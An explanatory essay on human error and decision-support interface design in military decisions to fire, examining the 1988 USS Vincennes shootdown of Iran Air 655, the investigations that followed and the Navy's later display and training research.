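# Operator Error and Interface Design in Military Decisions to Fire

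## Displays, rules of engagement and what counts as operator error

Military crews often decide whether to fire without seeing the target. A ship's watch team, a missile battery or a staff choosing targets for an air strike works from a decision-support interface, which consists of the screens, symbols, alerts and recommendations that show people what is around them and what they might do. Sometimes the picture is false, or the crew misreads it, and the weapon strikes an airliner, a school or a friendly aircraft. A wrong engagement is an attack on friendly forces, civilians or a protected site that the attackers mistook for a lawful target. Friendly fire is a wrong engagement against the attacker's own side.

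Operator error is a common explanation for a mistaken decision to fire. An operator here is anyone who acts on what the system shows, from the sailor at a console to the commander who gives the order. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, based on leaked findings, soon reported that blame had fallen on the men at the consoles and not on the ship's radar and computers. Judging such a verdict requires knowing what the crew could see, what their orders allowed, and what kind of failure "error" refers to.

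### From radar contact to missile launch

A warship's combat information center is the room where the crew reads sensor data on displays and officers control the weapons. Rear Admiral William Fogarty described the one aboard the Vincennes in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The equipment has aged, but the order of the crew's steps is still useful for following one unidentified aircraft as it takes off from a coastal airfield shared by fighters and airliners and heads for the ship.

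The cruiser's radar picks up the Airbus at 47 nautical miles. Aegis, the system that links the ship's radar, computers and missiles, opens a track, which is a record of one detected object with a number, a position, a course and an identity label. The crew sees a symbol with a short line showing heading and speed. Fogarty found that the radar operators could not judge the size of a contact from any angle, so an Airbus and a fighter look alike to them. By this stage the computer has grouped a series of radar echoes as one object and assigned it a track number, which the crew uses to match spoken reports to the right symbol.

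An operator on the Vincennes, following a set procedure, gave the aircraft the identity label "unknown-assumed enemy" as it left the coast and crossed over water. This label is a default, assigned before anyone has learned anything about the aircraft itself. Even so, Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that a captain would have to treat a possible hostile in the same way as a known fighter.

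The crew then queries the aircraft by identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio signal that the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Some types of code, called modes, are for military aircraft, while Mode III is for civil traffic. Fogarty called Mode III the least reliable because every aircraft can send it, and observers had seen Iranian military aircraft use all three common modes. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be friendly or hostile. Iranian fighters that threatened American ships in April 1988 had sent no code all day. The software also decides which reply belongs to which track. The Vincennes had a separate indicator that displayed replies from a range interval the operator set by hand, and this interval did not move with the aircraft. Two people checking the same aircraft could therefore read different replies.

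An operator who selected a track on a console saw its course, speed, altitude, bearing, range and IFF replies on a small readout. The captain and his senior officers relied heavily on four large screens, each 42 inches square, which displayed a flat map of symbols. An operator could attach a typed tag of up to 24 characters to any track, and a guess looked the same as a tag based on good evidence. The large screens could not display altitude in real time, though Fogarty counted it among the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. To get the altitude, an officer had to look down at another display or rely on a spoken report over the ship's internal circuit. Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept an automated cue without enough checking, or miss a problem because no cue appeared.

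The ship now calls the aircraft on two distress frequencies, one military and one civil, and asks it to turn away. An attacker may not answer, but neither may an airline pilot who is busy with the climb and not listening. The warnings of 1988 also left pilots to work out which aircraft the ship meant. An aircraft's failure to react when the ship locks on with fire-control radar doesn't show that it is hostile, because airliners normally carry no receiver that would detect the radar. Experience made crews more inclined to suspect an attacker. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners.

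If the aircraft keeps coming, the captain tells his superior what he intends to do and asks for agreement. The admiral who agreed in 1988 had no usable live data link, so he could not check the identification that the Vincennes had radioed to him. A supervisor then pressed a "firing authorize" button, and the captain turned a key about seven minutes after the first radar contact. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew made that judgement using symbols and defaults that other people had chosen long before.

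### Rules of engagement and hostile intent

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when a force may fire, including in self-defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005) gave American commanders a baseline for operations worldwide. The central provision, which appears in the Navy training text *Marine Corps Embassy Security Guards and other special security*, is that a unit commander always keeps the "inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent means signs that an attack is imminent, and it may justify firing first. Once a competent authority has declared a force hostile, troops may engage it without waiting for a hostile act or signs of hostile intent.

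Defending the ship is an obligation, so a captain who waits too long to fire also fails in his duty. Crowe recalled that after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, American commanders received revised rules and a reminder that they need not take fire before responding.

Rules of this kind cannot list every case in advance, because most signs of intent could be innocent or hostile. Commercial air routes covered at least half of the navigable Gulf, so an aircraft inside one might be an airliner or an attacker using the route as cover. Crowe thought that an attacker would probably prefer a corridor if it confused his target. Fogarty held that only visual identification was certain, and the United States had too few aircraft in the region to provide it around the clock, so a rule that demanded certainty would leave ships open to attack. If ships instead fired at every aircraft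 that came close and did not answer, they would eventually hit an airliner, since at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the air traffic centre in Oman in a single week of July 1988.

The captain has to apply a standard written beforehand by people who are not at the console. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a US Army manual, instructs military lawyers to learn how weapons and plans work, and planners to learn the legal limits on force, so that together they can produce usable rules. Neither can supply the evidence for a particular decision to fire. The crew infers intent from altitude, speed, course and radio silence, so a screen that presents altitude poorly makes the crew more likely to misapply the law.

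A decision to fire can therefore comply with the rules of engagement and still be wrong. Fogarty concluded that the captain of the Vincennes had fired within the rules, and he recommended leaving them unchanged. Outsiders can check only part of his reasoning, because the U.S. Department of Defense deleted the rules from the public version of the investigation, except for a sentence on the captain's primary duty to defend his ship.

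### Slips, mistakes and violations

Much of the vocabulary for human failure comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. His *Understanding adverse events* (1995) separates failures of execution from failures of planning. A slip is a wrong action taken while following a right plan, as when an operator means to read out an aircraft's altitude but reads out its range. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended. If a captain fires within the rules because reports lead him to believe a fighter is attacking, and the aircraft turns out to be an airliner, he has made a mistake. Violations are problems of motivation rather than information handling. An officer who knowingly omits a required warning commits a violation whatever the aircraft turns out to be.

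Distinguishing types of error matters because their remedies differ. A better readout may prevent a slip but will do little about an officer who skips warnings. A mistake is a difficult case because the person followed training and orders, and the only error was a false picture of the situation.

American military safety investigators work with a similar division. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) has codes for performance errors, such as misreading an instrument, and for errors of judgement, such as poorly assessing a risk in real time. Another group, known deviations, covers deliberate rule-breaking that was not meant to cause harm. This group was previously called "violations", according to The Mobility Forum's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0* (2024). It includes plain indiscipline, but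 also work-arounds that leaders accept and bad habits that a whole unit has come to regard as normal, so a unit can be partly responsible for a deliberate breach.

### Judging a decision after its outcome

The same guide opens by stating that human error remains the leading cause of the department's mishaps, and a few lines later it states that mishaps are rarely attributable to one person's failure. Reason's work explains how both can be true. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) distinguished active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses in design, training, staffing or procedure that exist before an accident and help to cause it. Designers, procedure writers and senior managers create latent conditions, sometimes through defensible decisions, and the weaknesses may lie dormant for years. Some, such as time pressure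 and understaffing, make errors more likely, while others, such as an alarm that nobody trusts, leave lasting holes in the defences. Reason pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep moving, with an accident occurring when the holes momentarily line up.

A large screen that did not show altitude fits the definition, because it was in place before any particular crew came on watch and did no harm on most days.

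Anyone who looks long enough at a large organisation will find latent conditions in it, so finding one after an accident does not establish that it contributed. Under the U.S. Department of Defense guide, investigators are to write an evidence-based statement for every code they choose, and drop the code if they have difficulty writing one. The guide also treats every unsafe act as having at least one precondition, so the presence of preconditions in a report is not independent evidence for the theory of latent conditions. Figures from other trades do not transfer easily either. Reason cited an estimate that about 90 per cent of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless, but this does not establish what share of wrong engagements would be.

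Hindsight bias, the opposite danger, is judging a past decision by knowledge that came only with its outcome. An investigator who knows that the aircraft was an airliner can pick out the reports that pointed that way and wonder how anyone missed them. Fogarty's analysts had weeks to reconstruct the track second by second from the ship's data tapes, while the crew had heard the same facts mixed with false ones during a gun battle with small boats. Investigators who allow for hindsight can still fairly criticize a decision using information that was on the operator's own console at the time.

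One safeguard is the substitution test, which Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, took from Neil Johnston. The investigator asks whether another person from the same line of work, with comparable qualifications and experience, would probably have behaved differently in the same position, given how events unfolded and how those involved perceived them in real time. If not, Johnston held, blame serves only "to obscure systemic deficiencies and to blame one of the victims". Reason suggested also asking the individual's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done the same.

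Reason placed the substitution test late in a decision tree. The investigator first asks whether the person intended both the act and the harm, which would suggest sabotage or something like it. The next questions are whether drugs or alcohol were involved and whether the person knowingly broke a safe operating procedure. If the person did break one, the investigator checks that the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. If it was not, the system induced the violation. If there was no such breach, the investigator applies the substitution test. If a comparable person would probably have done the same, the error is blameless, although a history of unsafe acts may call for training or counselling. If a comparable person would have done better, the investigator looks for gaps in training, selection or experience before considering negligence.

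The test relies on a guess about what another qualified officer would have done, and the colleagues who make that guess usually know how the incident ended. Putting other crews through the same few minutes in a simulator would replace some of the guesswork with evidence. If the result favours the officer because any qualified colleague would also have fired, then every ship with the same equipment and training is at risk of the same accident.

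Johnston's test and Reason's tree both leave room for blame. Reason thought a "no-blame" culture was neither feasible nor desirable. Sidney Dekker's *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* sets out the usual argument for a line between tolerable and culpable behaviour, which is that without one "anything goes". That is bad for morale and for management's credibility, and it gives people little reason to report their errors. A just culture policy protects honest error and its reporting, but not recklessness or intent.

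### Command investigations and safety investigations

What witnesses say is affected by who questions them. A command investigation is an inquiry that a commander orders and that may lead to discipline. On the day of the shootdown, General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, appointed Fogarty to conduct a formal one. Fogarty designated four officers, including the captain, as parties and held a week of hearings. His report ended with findings of fact, opinions and recommendations, and the first recommendation concerned whether to discipline anyone.

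Safety investigations look for causes in order to prevent future accidents. American military safety investigators can promise witnesses that commanders will not use their testimony as grounds for discipline, because people who expect punishment will leave out embarrassing details, and those details often explain the error. Reason drew this lesson from civil aviation, where he wanted the body that collects reports kept separate from the one that imposes penalties. Under a scheme that NASA runs, the American aviation regulator waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an inadvertent violation, with exceptions for crimes, accidents and incompetence. Reports rose from about 400 a month initially to more than 2,000 a month in the mid-1990s. The increase is good evidence that pilots trusted the promise, but weaker evidence that it made flying safer.

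Keeping testimony confidential protects witnesses, but it also keeps the testimony largely out of public view. Much of what outsiders know about wrong engagements comes from command investigations, where witnesses knew their careers might depend on their answers.

Either kind of inquiry may conclude that an operator made a reasonable choice that turned out to be wrong. How to keep the next operator from making it depends on the cause. If the fault lay in the individual, removing or retraining that person should be enough. If Reason was right that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors "regardless of the people involved", a new crew with the same screens, procedures and training remains liable to repeat the error. Wrong engagements have been rare since 1987, so a decade without one after a dismissal or a software change is weak evidence that the remedy worked. A second accident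 under the same conditions is much stronger evidence that those conditions contributed to the error.

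## USS Stark and USS Vincennes, 1987 to 1988

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the American frigate USS Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf, where Iran and Iraq were attacking merchant ships during their war. Iraq made 153 of the two countries' 248 attacks on ships between March 1984 and June 1987, according to *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis (Dotterway, 1992). The crew of an American radar aircraft had alerted the Stark to an Iraqi F-1 fighter, which the frigate's crew tracked but did not fire on. The fighter's pilot launched two Exocet missiles at the Stark, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors.

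The Navy punished the Stark's officers for failing to defend the ship. Captain Glenn Brindel lost his command, and he and Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, who was running the combat information center, received letters of reprimand. Brindel retired and Moncrief resigned.

Admiral Crowe said the rules of engagement revised after the attack on the Stark "clarified" a captain's authority to act against hostile intent, but much of that authority was older. The supplementary rules for the Gulf that Fogarty reproduced in his investigation for the U.S. Department of Defense include a passage dated September 1986, eight months before the attack. It describes suicide attack as the most serious threat, and the likely attacker as a craft that behaves normally until the last moment. Another passage reads "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." After May 1987 the emphasis changed more than the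 rules did, since captains now knew what had happened to an officer who waited. In September 1987 the Joint Chiefs of Staff also reissued a notice asking pilots in the region to monitor the distress frequencies, and warned that aircraft that did not answer could be at risk, but few airlines changed their routes.

Less than fourteen months after the Stark attack, Captain Will Rogers III of the cruiser USS Vincennes fired on an airliner. Fogarty listed "the thought of the Stark incident" among the pressures on Rogers.

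### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

The Vincennes had never been in combat. It had left San Diego on five days' notice and missed two of the exercises that normally preceded a Gulf deployment, but its readiness ratings were the highest available, and the crew trained on the way. In an exercise off the Philippines, they picked out 17 attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic, relying mainly on Mode IV, the encrypted IFF signal that friendly military aircraft answer. This method was of little use for telling an Iranian fighter from an Iranian airliner, because neither answers Mode IV.

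Rogers had also moved his best air-warfare officer from the console that ran the ship's own air defence to a seat beside him, as air-warfare adviser for the whole American force. This officer also had to talk to headquarters in Bahrain by radio. A less experienced officer took over the console. Rogers had certified him for the watch, although he had not finished the formal qualification for the console.

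Times are in Iranian local time. At about 07:00 the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw Iranian Revolutionary Guard gunboats near merchant ships, and the Vincennes later went north to investigate. At 09:45 the Vincennes's helicopter reported that some of the boats had fired on it, and the helicopter's crew saw puffs of smoke about 100 yards away. Rogers took tactical control of the Montgomery and headed toward the boats at high speed. At 10:09 he asked for permission to open fire. Headquarters asked him to check that the boats were not leaving, and he replied that they were approaching. Both ships opened fire at 10:13.

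Four minutes later Iran Air 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas and headed towards the battle. The control tower had previously warned airliners about fighting but did not warn this one. The pilot had set his transponder to a civil code, Mode III 6760, and it transmitted that code until the missiles struck.

The Vincennes recorded its radar data and many of its console actions on magnetic tape. The table shows the aircraft's recorded flight alongside events in the combat information center.

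| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) | In the combat information center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | not given | Radar detects the aircraft over the runway |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | An operator announces a military IFF reply; others repeat "F-14" |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | 350 | Rogers tells headquarters he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
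| 10:22 | 22 | 9,200 | 360 | Warnings continue; Rogers holds fire at 20 miles |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | Reports of falling altitude follow within the minute |
| 10:24:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 | 380 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | The missiles hit |

The crew identified the Airbus as an F-14 because of a mistake with the separate IFF indicator. The identification supervisor, a petty officer, selected the aircraft as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the indicator stayed set to receive replies from the area around the runway. Weather that morning had formed a duct, a layer of air that carries radio signals beyond their normal range. Fogarty thought a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas had answered on Mode II with code 1100,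 which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. General Crist's endorsement quotes the supervisor's call as "Mode II-1100, breaks as F-14".

The ship's main computer queried air tracks once a minute and matched each reply to its track. For the Airbus, it recorded only Mode III replies with the code 6760. After the aircraft was reported as an F-14, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped maintain the air picture, queried it again and received only a Mode III reply, which a fighter could also have sent. Another operator typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on a large screen.

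Other evidence pointed to an airliner. The identification supervisor had looked at the airline schedule on his console when the track first appeared. Flight 655 was due to leave at 09:50 that day, Sunday 3 July, but it was 27 minutes late. American ships in the Gulf had received their first airline schedules only five days earlier. At about 10:21 an officer watching the aircraft climb slowly said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial air, to Rogers and his adviser. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. He also found it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor, which was 20 miles wide but appeared as a single line on the adviser's screen.

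The American ships broadcast five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. An airliner would not normally have listened to the military frequency, where the Vincennes's operators addressed an "Iranian F-14". Their warnings on the civil frequency gave a course and speed that the pilot would have had to recognise as his own. The frigate USS Sides gave the clearest warning, at about 10:23, identifying the aircraft by its transponder code. Fogarty thought that the pilot, who was busy climbing and talking to controllers, probably wasn't monitoring the civil frequency. Obeying a warning was also risky, as on 8 June, when a British Airways flight turned as the USS Halyburton directed and had a near miss with another airliner.

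Rogers did not fire at 20 miles, partly because his electronic sensors had picked up no fighter radar from the aircraft. He ordered his crew to aim a fire-control radar at it. An operator repeatedly pressed the button to request this, but late in the following minute the inexperienced officer at the air-defence console had still not finished authorising it. During the engagement that officer also pressed buttons for assigning and engaging, and the console kept displaying "select weapon".

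### The reports of a descent

The Airbus climbed from take-off until the missiles struck it. Fogarty found that the range and altitude reports reaching Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at 10:23:45. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting that the aircraft was descending, and by some accounts he was shouting. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds later.

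According to Fogarty's list, the small console readout showed current altitude but not rate of climb, and had no arrow or word for climbing or descending. To tell that an aircraft was descending, the operator had to remember an earlier altitude and compare it with the new one. In his review, Crowe suggested that the large screens, which lacked live altitude, should indicate "ascending" or "descending", so he too seems to have seen the gap.

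Fogarty suggested that the false reports arose because the coordinator read out the range and others heard it as altitude, or because he confused the two figures on his readout. This is plausible because the Airbus was at 12,370 feet when its range was 12 miles, so "twelve" would have been right for either. As the aircraft came closer, its range fell while its altitude kept rising. According to Crist, the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is what a listener would conclude on hearing the range and taking it for thousands of feet. The coordinator later recalled an altitude of 10,000 feet at a range of 10 miles. In Reason's terms this would be a slip, and the readout made it easier by showing the two numbers without indicating whether either was rising or falling.

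The slip does not explain everything the witnesses remembered. One said the descent began between 25 and 20 miles, others said 20 miles, and the coordinator said about 15. Another testified that he heard the target had dropped by 5,000 or 6,000 feet, though his own console had no altitude readout. Several recalled an altitude near 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these memories to the 33rd second after the missiles hit, when the wreck was falling through that height. Crowe noted that three other members of the watch supported the coordinator, but he could not tell whether they had reached their beliefs independently. They shared crowded voice circuits, and some wrote down their figures only after the launch.

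### The second aircraft

Rogers had another explanation. The American ships shared their tracks over a radio data link called Link 11, and the Vincennes had reported the Airbus as track 4474 at take-off. The Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, and within a few minutes the operators on the Vincennes were using 4131 too. At about 10:21 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and reported a friendly strike aircraft, 100 miles or more to the south-east, as track 4474. Anyone who entered 4474 after that would have received the strike aircraft's position, speed and altitude.

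Dotterway, an Air Force captain, tested this idea in her thesis. She plotted the altitudes, ranges and speeds that witnesses remembered, used regression and correlation to compare them with the tapes, and interviewed Rogers. She concluded that the data supported his account, that the main problem was the failure to distinguish between two aircraft, and that stress mattered less than the investigators had thought. A later paper in the school's archive, *The Vicennes incident*, more cautiously presents the mix-up as one possible explanation for the confusion over the flight path.

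The strongest evidence that the reuse of track number 4474 misled the crew is the speed the Vincennes reported for its target. After the launch, the ship reported that the target had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots, but the Airbus never exceeded about 385 knots. The tapes show that one operator selected the new track 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, and its recorded speed was 448 knots. Fogarty's finding that no track-number crossover had occurred does not rule out the hypothesis, because he based it on the fact that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, and the hypothesis depends on the reuse of 4474. The tapes also could not record what Rogers, his adviser or the tactical action officer selected on their own consoles, so they would not show a mistaken entry there.

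Other details count against this explanation. The readout for the second aircraft gave an altitude of 11,900 feet, higher than the Airbus at that moment, and a range of 110 miles, which an operator following a target 20-odd miles away should have noticed. The system dropped track 4474 forty seconds later, by about 10:23:40, before the false altitude reports reached Rogers. The second aircraft also had nothing to do with the Mode II reply. A witness's memory of a wrong speed could come from another aircraft or from a colleague's shouted report, and a regression on memories can't separate the two.

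The hypothesis might therefore explain some of the early confusion, particularly among those who remembered a descent beyond 20 miles, but it fits the last half-minute poorly. It is useful for design whether or not the reused number caused the shootdown, since the tapes confirm that during the engagement the system gave a different aircraft a number that the crew had just been using.

### The official verdict

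Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received and that no American had been negligent or culpable. The Aegis system had worked as designed, and its recorded data were accurate. He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer alone.

Investigators then had to explain why the crew's accounts differed from the tapes. At Fogarty's request, Navy medical staff sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Once the coordinator believed that the aircraft was an F-14, he may have unconsciously interpreted later information as signs of an attack, which the specialists called scenario fulfilment. Fogarty also thought that the coordinator had seen the officer at the air-defence console as a weak leader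 and had begun to take over.

The two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Crowe thought they had not been critical. Even if no one had called the aircraft an F-14, he reasoned, it would still have been silent, assumed to be an enemy, and approaching from a military airfield during a battle, and one altitude report was unlikely to have settled the question. He argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility, because its boats had started the fight and its authorities had let an airliner fly into it. Fogarty had written only that Iran "must share the responsibility". Crowe also judged the aircraft's failure to monitor the distress frequency more harshly, calling it "significantly negligent", while Fogarty had observed that the pilot was busy.

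Crist's endorsement, published with the report by the U.S. Department of Defense, supported Rogers's decision but singled out his air-warfare adviser for criticism. This officer could have seen that the aircraft was climbing by glancing at the readout directly in front of him. Instead he accepted the coordinator's shouted reports and told Rogers as fact that the aircraft was diving towards the ship. Crist thought that this last report "may have been pivotal". He rejected Fogarty's first recommendation and issued an administrative censure. Censors removed the recipient's name, but the adviser is the only officer whose performance Crist questioned at length.

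Crowe recommended withdrawing the officer's non-punitive letter, and the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, agreed in a memorandum included in another copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report. Crowe did not think the officer's performance had been culpable. He also argued that a non-punitive letter is meant to be a private lesson that does not affect a career, which was hardly possible after so much publicity. No one was left with a formal penalty. Rogers remained in command until 1989, and the Navy later awarded him the Legion of Merit for his time as captain.

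### Critics of the captain and the inquiry

The best-placed critic was Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, which was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. One of his crew thought it was the regular pilgrim flight, the sailors' name for Flight 655, and said he had reported this, but the officer he named did not remember it. Fogarty's timeline also includes an officer on the Sides who judged the aircraft no threat because it was not heading for his ship, it was emitting no radar signals, he knew the F-14 had limited ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had been harmless. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention elsewhere. In 1989 Carlson wrote in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, that the Vincennes had shown little restraint in the month before the shootdown. He also reproached himself for not pressing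 for another check of the IFF signal.

Carlson's criticism covers more than the last seven minutes. Rogers had little time to study the aircraft during a gun battle, but critics argue that he helped bring the battle about. *Newsweek* made this case in 1992 and accused officials of hiding that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. Crowe denied that there had been a cover-up. Fogarty's report includes a line stating that the ship entered Iranian territorial waters during the engagement, but it does not give the time. Two of the warnings to the Airbus, at 10:19 and 10:21, described the Vincennes as being in international waters. The rules allowed a ship to pursue an attacker into territorial waters only while the attacker still posed an imminent threat. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had applied the rules correctly to both the boats and the aircraft, but Fogarty's opinions do not discuss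 the crossing into Iranian waters.

The record supports parts of both cases. No merchant ship had asked for help that morning, and two of the boats had turned towards the American ships while others manoeuvred erratically. But the helicopter crew reported gunfire, sailors on both ships reported small-arms fire, and a superior officer gave permission after asking whether the boats were leaving. Rogers also said he had been prepared to break off until the boats began closing.

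The inquiry had its own weaknesses. Fogarty was the director of policy and plans at Central Command, and Crist, who appointed him, also commanded the admiral who had agreed to the launch. Specialists from the office responsible for Aegis helped to assess its performance. The medical team arrived after the formal hearing had closed, so the officers under investigation couldn't question its opinion there. Fogarty also had neither the wreckage nor the flight recorder, which he listed among the items that Iran could best provide. These weaknesses don't show that his findings were wrong. The crew of the Sides independently confirmed the civil code and the climb, which makes the tapes credible. The finding of unconscious distortion has less support, since it would fit almost any disagreement between a witness and a recording, and Fogarty offered a simpler explanation.

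It is still uncertain who first called the aircraft an F-14, which aircraft sent the Mode II reply, how the altitude reports arose, and whether Rogers would have fired without them. Some of the crew thought the F-14 report had come from the ship's intelligence space, but the staff there denied making it.

### Would another crew have fired?

Under Johnston's substitution test, investigators consider whether a comparable crew would probably have done the same. They have to apply the test to each error separately because the answers differ.

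Any crew would have labelled the Airbus an assumed enemy, because the regional command required that label for every track that originated in Iran. Crist ordered a correction to the word "all" in that requirement after the accident. Another crew could easily have made the IFF mistake, since the operator had to move the listening interval by hand and nothing in the display linked a stray reply to its true source. Fogarty recommended advising operators throughout the Aegis fleet and finding a way to make the interval follow the selected track, which suggests that he did not think the mistake was unique to one petty officer. Most crews would have had the same trouble interpreting the pilot's silence, since the rules and briefings treated an unanswered warning as a sign of danger.

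Accepting the altitude reports is harder to excuse. Several people on the Vincennes had the correct figures. The operators who broadcast the warnings read out altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet in turn, and the combat systems coordinator never saw a descent. Rogers's adviser had conflicting reports of a climb and a dive, and the altitude readout was in front of him. A comparable officer might well have checked it, but he would have had less than half a minute to do so, while the ship was turning hard at 30 knots with one gun jammed and books falling off the consoles.

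Some of the conditions were specific to this ship. Rogers chose to put his most experienced air-warfare officer on the radio and a newcomer on the air-defence console. Crist thought this removed a second check on the reports, but that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen the effect. Extra listeners and poor discipline also clogged the voice circuits. Another Aegis cruiser might have assigned its officers differently and had a quieter room. It is least certain whether another captain would have closed on the boats. That decision matters because the gunfight took most of Rogers's attention and made an air attack seem likely.

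The Sides is only partly comparable to the Vincennes. Its officers saw the aircraft climbing and did not consider it dangerous, but they were not fighting, and it was passing them rather than approaching. The officer who dismissed the threat was considering what an F-14 could do, so a crew could be wrong or unsure about the aircraft's identity and still decline to fire. In the three weeks before the shootdown, American ships challenged seven Iranian F-14s and shot none of them down, though Fogarty's figures do not include how close the F-14s came.

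The test's implications depend largely on whether Crowe or Crist was right. If Crowe was right that the errors made no difference, Rogers, like any captain bound by the same rules and defaults, had little reason to hold fire even with perfect altitude reports. That would clear him, but any airliner leaving Bandar Abbas during a battle would face the same risk of being shot down. If Crist was right that the reported dive was pivotal, a better-organised watch could have prevented the launch by checking the altitude, and it is fair to criticise the people who did not check it. It would still be worth asking why the altitude was on a small readout when the captain was looking at a 42-inch screen.

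## What the US Navy changed after the Vincennes, 1988 to 2000

On 19 August 1988 Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, approved Fogarty's report and sent it to the Navy to act on its recommendations. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he announced the same day that the Navy would modify the displays on its Aegis cruisers and give Aegis operators psychological tests to make sure they were ready for combat. Modifying the displays implies that the equipment made errors likely, while testing the operators implies that some people are unsuited to the work.

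Fogarty recommended that the Navy study combat stress on ships like the Vincennes and consider a psychological profile for their crews. General Crist, who reviewed Fogarty's report for the U.S. Department of Defense, suggested adding a stress-management programme with battle simulations that measured how people coped with peak overload.

Fogarty asked for an option to show altitude on the large screens, in addition to the change to the IFF indicator. Admiral Crowe and Carlucci had visited an Aegis mock-up and seen a partial reconstruction of the shootdown. Crowe thought afterward that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and should not have to look back and forth between displays to find it.

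Fogarty also wanted crews to practise for places like the Gulf. He suggested that in live missile exercises some target drones could fly like airliners, with airline codes, close to simulated attackers. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported a similar complaint from a former captain of an Aegis cruiser in the Gulf, who thought the Navy's preoccupation with a war against the Soviet Union had left sailors poorly prepared for waters where possible attackers mixed with civil traffic.

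| Recommendation | Made by | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Study combat stress and consider a psychological profile for operators | Fogarty | The Navy funded a long research programme; screening unconfirmed |
| Train crews to pick out airliners among attackers | Fogarty | Researchers built such scenarios for a simulator; wider use unconfirmed |
| Keep the captain's air-warfare adviser off the radio | Fogarty | Left to the captain of the Vincennes; outcome unconfirmed |
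| Make the IFF interval follow the selected track | Fogarty | Not done by June 1992 |
| Offer altitude on the large screens | Fogarty | Unconfirmed |
| Show whether a track is ascending or descending | Crowe | Missing from conventional systems in 1996 |
| Reword the radio warnings | Fogarty | Crist kept a version already in use |

The warnings to aircraft changed fastest, and by 5 August 1988 the American task force in the Gulf had issued a revised text. Crist considered it adequate, so he rejected Fogarty's wording, which began with the aircraft's transponder code, a number its pilot could recognise. He also rejected a proposed message telling Iran that American forces would presume an aircraft harmless only above 25,000 feet, because the international civil aviation body was already dealing with the matter.

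The IFF indicator took much longer to fix. In June 1992, nearly four years after the shootdown, Dotterway wrote that operators could still match a reply to the wrong aircraft, and that this would remain true until the Navy changed the software or hardware. She worked from unclassified sources, so she might not have known of a repair in progress.

Crowe's suggestion fared no better. In 1996 Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, described an experimental display with an arrow that showed whether an aircraft's altitude was rising, steady or falling. They wrote that officers using conventional systems had to infer the trend themselves.

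### Recognising a situation

The experimental display came from the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme, which the Office of Naval Research sponsored for most of the 1990s. The attack on the Stark and the shootdown by the Vincennes prompted the programme. Congress had also heard from five psychologists, who concluded that "predictable failings of human judgment under intense stress compounded by complex technology" had contributed to the airliner's destruction. A Navy laboratory in San Diego worked on displays, and one in Orlando worked on training.

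The programme's name came from the stress theory, but much of the research was about how experienced officers decide. Older decision aids relied on a formal method in which a person lists the options, chooses and weights the criteria, scores every option and picks the one with the highest total. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) argued that nobody can do this with only a few minutes and incomplete information.

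They turned instead to the recognition-primed decision model of the psychologist Gary Klein. In this model, an experienced person compares the situation with remembered cases. A good match brings to mind a plausible goal, the cues to watch, what should happen next and an action that worked before. In a simple case, he takes that action. In a harder one, he first imagines carrying it out and looks for problems. If he finds a flaw, he adjusts the action or tries the next most typical one. He considers options one at a time and stops at the first that seems workable.

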